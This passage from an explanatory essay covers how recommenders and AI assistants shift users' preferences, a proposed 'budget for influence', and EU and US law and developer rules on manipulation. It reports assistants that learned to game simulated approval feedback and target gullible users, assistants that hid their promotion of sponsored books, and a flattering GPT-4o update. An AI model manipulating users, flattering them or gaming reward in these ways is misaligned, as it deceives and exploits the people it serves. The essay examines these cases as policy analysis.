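where r is what each kind of music is worth to her. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 recommendations ahead. In this model, a user who is too short-sighted just accepts what the system prefers. The burden is heaviest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one she really wants, although in that case she also loses less by giving in.

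Shirali finds that a signal requiring a little effort can help, such as an extra click to show disinterest. Say the effort of a click counts as a loss of 1, and the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music does. She then has to refuse the singer only about half the time, for an average loss of 4, plus 1 for the click. Her required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. A "not interested" button would provide this signal, provided the system responds to it.

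The result is purely theoretical and relies on optimistic assumptions about the user. Shirali assumes that she knows what each item is worth to her and that her interests stay fixed throughout a session. He also assumes that the system has worked out users' strategies. The button therefore helps someone whose feed serves her impulses at the expense of her goals, but not someone whose goals the feed has already changed. If Alice has stopped minding burgers, she has no reason to click "not interested" on one.

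### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran bring several of these remedies together in what they call constructive alignment. They argue that every design influences people's preferences, so developers should govern how those preferences develop over time. A system would try to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, within five constraints:

- It should not set her wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
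- She should still endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on how far a system may move someone works like a budget. At each step, a developer compares the preferences she would be expected to have with the system to those she would be expected to have under some baseline, and measures the distance between them. The sum of these distances must stay below a fixed amount B:

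Σ distance(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences under the baseline) ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and haven't tested it. They leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline, so the problem of working out what would have happened otherwise remains. Because the formula compares averages, a system that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes might appear not to have moved her. Measuring each possible change before averaging, as performative power does, would fix that. The formula also penalizes a lasting change at every step, so a tutor who gave a seven-year-old a love of reading would still be penalized for it when she was thirty.

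In Alice's case, the outcome depends on the budget, because the other four constraints could all allow the assistant to soothe her. Soothing reduces the conflict among her preferences, and she is satisfied when she looks back. If she has kept an accurate view of the risks, her beliefs are no worse, and she can still order a salad. The budget would stop the soothing only if someone had set it low enough and chosen a baseline in which she kept to her diet.

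The obvious objection is that governing people's preferences also steers them. A system that follows these rules has to predict what a person will come to want and choose its actions partly to keep those wants within bounds set by someone else. Kanwal and Tran partly accept this, since they say the framework can't work without value judgements about which changes count as improvements. They also think that leaving people alone is sometimes the wrong standard, for example when someone's preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that a system may then have to intervene. A developer who agreed would have to decide which of her users' preferences were of that kind.

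Their best reply is that the alternative isn't neutral either. A recommender trained only on clicks already shapes people, and its training takes no account of how it changes them. Users and critics can at least dispute a written limit. The reply is strongest for the budget, which limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences but not in which direction. It is weaker for the rule about inner conflict, which favours people whose wants and values agree. The young nobleman who gave away his estates would have had an easier life, and fewer conflicting desires, if a patient adviser had talked him out of his ideals.

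## What do laws and developers' own rules forbid?

No company has to adopt a budget for influence or any other design that researchers have proposed. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the law that deals most directly with manipulation by AI. It bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of some vulnerable groups, but only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Much of the influence that researchers have measured would therefore be legal.

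### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

A company breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if four things are true at once:

- It puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she wouldn't otherwise have made.
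- The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first draft of the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the addition of purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques to amendments from the European Parliament.

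According to the February 2025 version of *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. A system might have picked up manipulation from its training data or learned to game human feedback. The therapy assistants that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to game feedback. A company has a defence if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company took appropriate precautions, though it is unclear whether behaviour that training rewarded could ever be incidental.

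The ban can apply even if people notice the influence, provided they can't control or resist it. It can also apply to true statements, since the EU's highest court has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way. Regulators would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group a system targets, but they can consider the effect on a particular person if the system tailored its influence to her.

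Harm is the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is and how many people it affects. But the European Commission also says the effect on each individual must be significant, so a very slight change in millions of people would probably not qualify, even if it mattered a good deal to the population as a whole.

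### Persuasion and vulnerability

The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh what they hear. Manipulation is usually covert and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. But a language-learning app could use subliminal techniques without manipulating its users if they understood this and freely agreed to it.

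Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Recommendations count as persuasion if they rely on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. That example takes users' preferences as given, so it is little help in judging a recommender that helped to form them.

The European Commission also says the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the only harm to users is temporary discomfort, and the benefit to their health outweighs it. By the same reasoning, the assistant that chooses its facts to get a man walking would be legal, whichever philosophical account of manipulation is right.

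Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also applies only if there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. An algorithm that targets desperate people in poor postcodes with predatory loans could violate the ban. Loneliness isn't one of these vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it could violate Article 5(1)(a). The gullible users whom the simulated assistants learned to target wouldn't count as vulnerable either, unless they were also, for example, elderly or deeply in debt.

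Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them. No authority seems to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5 so far.

### A bookshop and a jazz feed

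Suppose an online bookshop used an assistant that Salvi and colleagues tested, which promoted sponsored books and hid that it was doing so. The hidden aim looks manipulative by the Commission's description. More people chose sponsored books with that assistant than with a neutral one, so some evidently chose books they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. It is arguable whether the assistant appreciably impaired their ability to decide. But a reader who spends a few dollars on a novel she may well enjoy hasn't suffered significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply. It might apply if the same assistant talked people into putting their savings into a bad investment.

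The feed that slowly gives a woman a love of jazz would meet fewer of the conditions. It uses no hidden images or sounds, and its effect on her taste may be incidental to keeping her watching. A distorted decision is also hard to identify, because she may have chosen each video knowing what it was, and her taste changed over hundreds of evenings. A regulator would have to show what she would have watched otherwise, which again raises the problem of the no-action baseline. Loving jazz does her no harm. The Commission's examples of harmless systems include a music service that infers its users' moods and picks songs to match.

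The result might differ if the feed had led a teenager into an eating disorder, because the harm would be clear. A regulator would still have to show that the feed used a forbidden technique and that it plausibly led to the illness. People are unlikely to complain if the only harm is that they now want something they used to reject, as with Alice's burgers.

### Rules for shops and platforms

Ordinary consumer law is more likely to protect the bookshop's customers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision she otherwise wouldn't. It doesn't require significant harm, so hiding an assistant's sponsorship could break it even when the product is a cheap novel.

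Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the site's blue tick misled people about which accounts were verified. The case concerned a false impression, so it doesn't show how the law applies to influence that creates no false impression.

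Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use, and Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make this option easy to find and to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

A feed without profiling can't learn an individual's weaknesses, but it can still influence her, for example by showing everyone whatever is popular. Leaving the algorithmic feed also may not undo the influence it has already had, as the experiment on X suggested.

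### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules for digital services. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that there is no timeline.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out two clarifications that matter for feeds and AI companions. First, continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so a trader could break the law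 by manipulating someone into staying online, even if she bought nothing. Second, personal circumstances could make someone vulnerable, although the wording quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog requires a circumstance grave enough to impair judgement.

The rule closest to the sponsored-book experiment is in the proposed Digital Fairness Act and covers AI agents that can buy things for people. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it the proposal's sharpest clause. If the agent's provider is paid for suggesting a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she has told it to buy without asking. An agent funded by subscriptions, with no such conflict, could buy without that confirmation.

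This rule applies to software that can act for its user with legal effect, so it seems not to cover an assistant that only recommends a book and leaves the user to buy it. Disclosure and a click may not be enough either, since warnings and "Sponsored" labels made little difference in that experiment.

For services that encourage compulsive use, the proposal would let adults turn some features off. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists autoplay, unprompted notifications, streaks and simulated relationships among them. Critics want these features off from the start. In the Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian politician Kathleen Van Brempt objects that the Commission makes users responsible for resisting apps designed to undermine their choices. Her group in Parliament also wants recommendations without personalisation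 to be the default. The work on users who try to retrain their feeds supports this criticism, because the people who most need to turn these features off may be the least likely to do so. But a default that people can change still leaves the choice with them, and many would turn personalisation back on.

### Influence without false claims in the United States

US federal law bans unfair and deceptive commercial practices. An assistant that conceals a payment for its recommendation might be deceptive, since an omission can mislead. If a practice doesn't mislead consumers, the Federal Trade Commission has to show that it is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't enough to count as substantial injury,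 and a changed taste would be even harder to present as one.

California and New York have passed laws that mainly require operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the user is talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. An early draft of the California law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, but legislators dropped that restriction. Neither law forbids a chatbot from gradually making someone prefer its company to their friends', as long as it doesn't pretend to be human.

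### What developers promise

Developers' own rules cover more kinds of influence than the law does. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its assistant Claude should behave, allows Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The January 2026 version lists as a warning sign of manipulation that Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling a person how it was influencing her, or would expect her to be upset if she found out. This resembles the disclosure test that philosophers discuss. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and foster only reliance a person would endorse on reflection.

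The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda. Under the spec, steering can include selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts or viewpoints. This is stricter than a ban on lying, and it describes what the most successful bookselling assistants did when they gave the other books flat descriptions. But those assistants were following a shop's instructions, so the agenda was arguably not their own. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses customise Claude and restrict what it does, but not use it to manipulate users against their interests.

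In January 2026 OpenAI published advertising principles for ChatGPT, promising to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. It also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The following month Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising. That removes one conflict of interest, but a company that sells subscriptions still gains when people enjoy its assistant enough to keep paying.

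Outsiders can only partly check these promises. They can question an assistant thousands of times and look for patterns, as Rienecker and colleagues did with brands, but they can't see which data or rewards produced the answers. The study by Salvi and colleagues was a rough check, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the models that promoted sponsored books when told to. It doesn't prove that either company broke its rules, since ordinary sales talk isn't necessarily manipulation. But instructions to hide the persuasion are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test. In the US, a company that publicly promises independent answers and then sells influence over them could face a deception case, so these documents may have some legal force.

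### Techniques, harms or conflicts of interest

Lawmakers disagree about which part of manipulation to target. The best argument for banning techniques is that regulators can act before anyone gets hurt, and companies can know in advance what they mustn't do. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban ten interface designs, such as false claims that a product is about to sell out, and let the Commission add to the list without new legislation. Such lists work less well for conversation. In the experiments, the use of familiar pressure tactics was a poor predictor of whether manipulation succeeded. An adviser can also steer someone by describing a book without enthusiasm, which no regulator could sensibly ban.

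Limiting the law to harmful influence avoids banning influence that people want. The smoking chatbot and a good coach may use some of the same methods as a swindler, and a law based only on methods would treat them alike. The limit also keeps officials from deciding which tastes people should have. However, the law usually misses small losses spread over many people, and it doesn't cover a changed preference unless some other harm results.

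*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If it is right, a company barred from using one manipulative design will look for another, so the law should address the incentives. Conflicts of interest are also easier to prove than manipulation, because a commission appears in the company's accounts, while proving that an assistant exploited a user's weakness requires knowing how the user reached a decision. Regulating incentives seems the most promising approach to steered purchases, particularly if the law required more than a label.

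A rule about payments from merchants is less suited to an assistant that learned to please. It wouldn't have covered the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because no sponsor had paid for it. To find the cause of such behaviour, a regulator would have to examine what the developer rewarded in training. The National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* reports that the European Commission would gain the power to inspect companies and demand explanations of their algorithms, but only for suspected breaches of consumer law that affect most of the EU.
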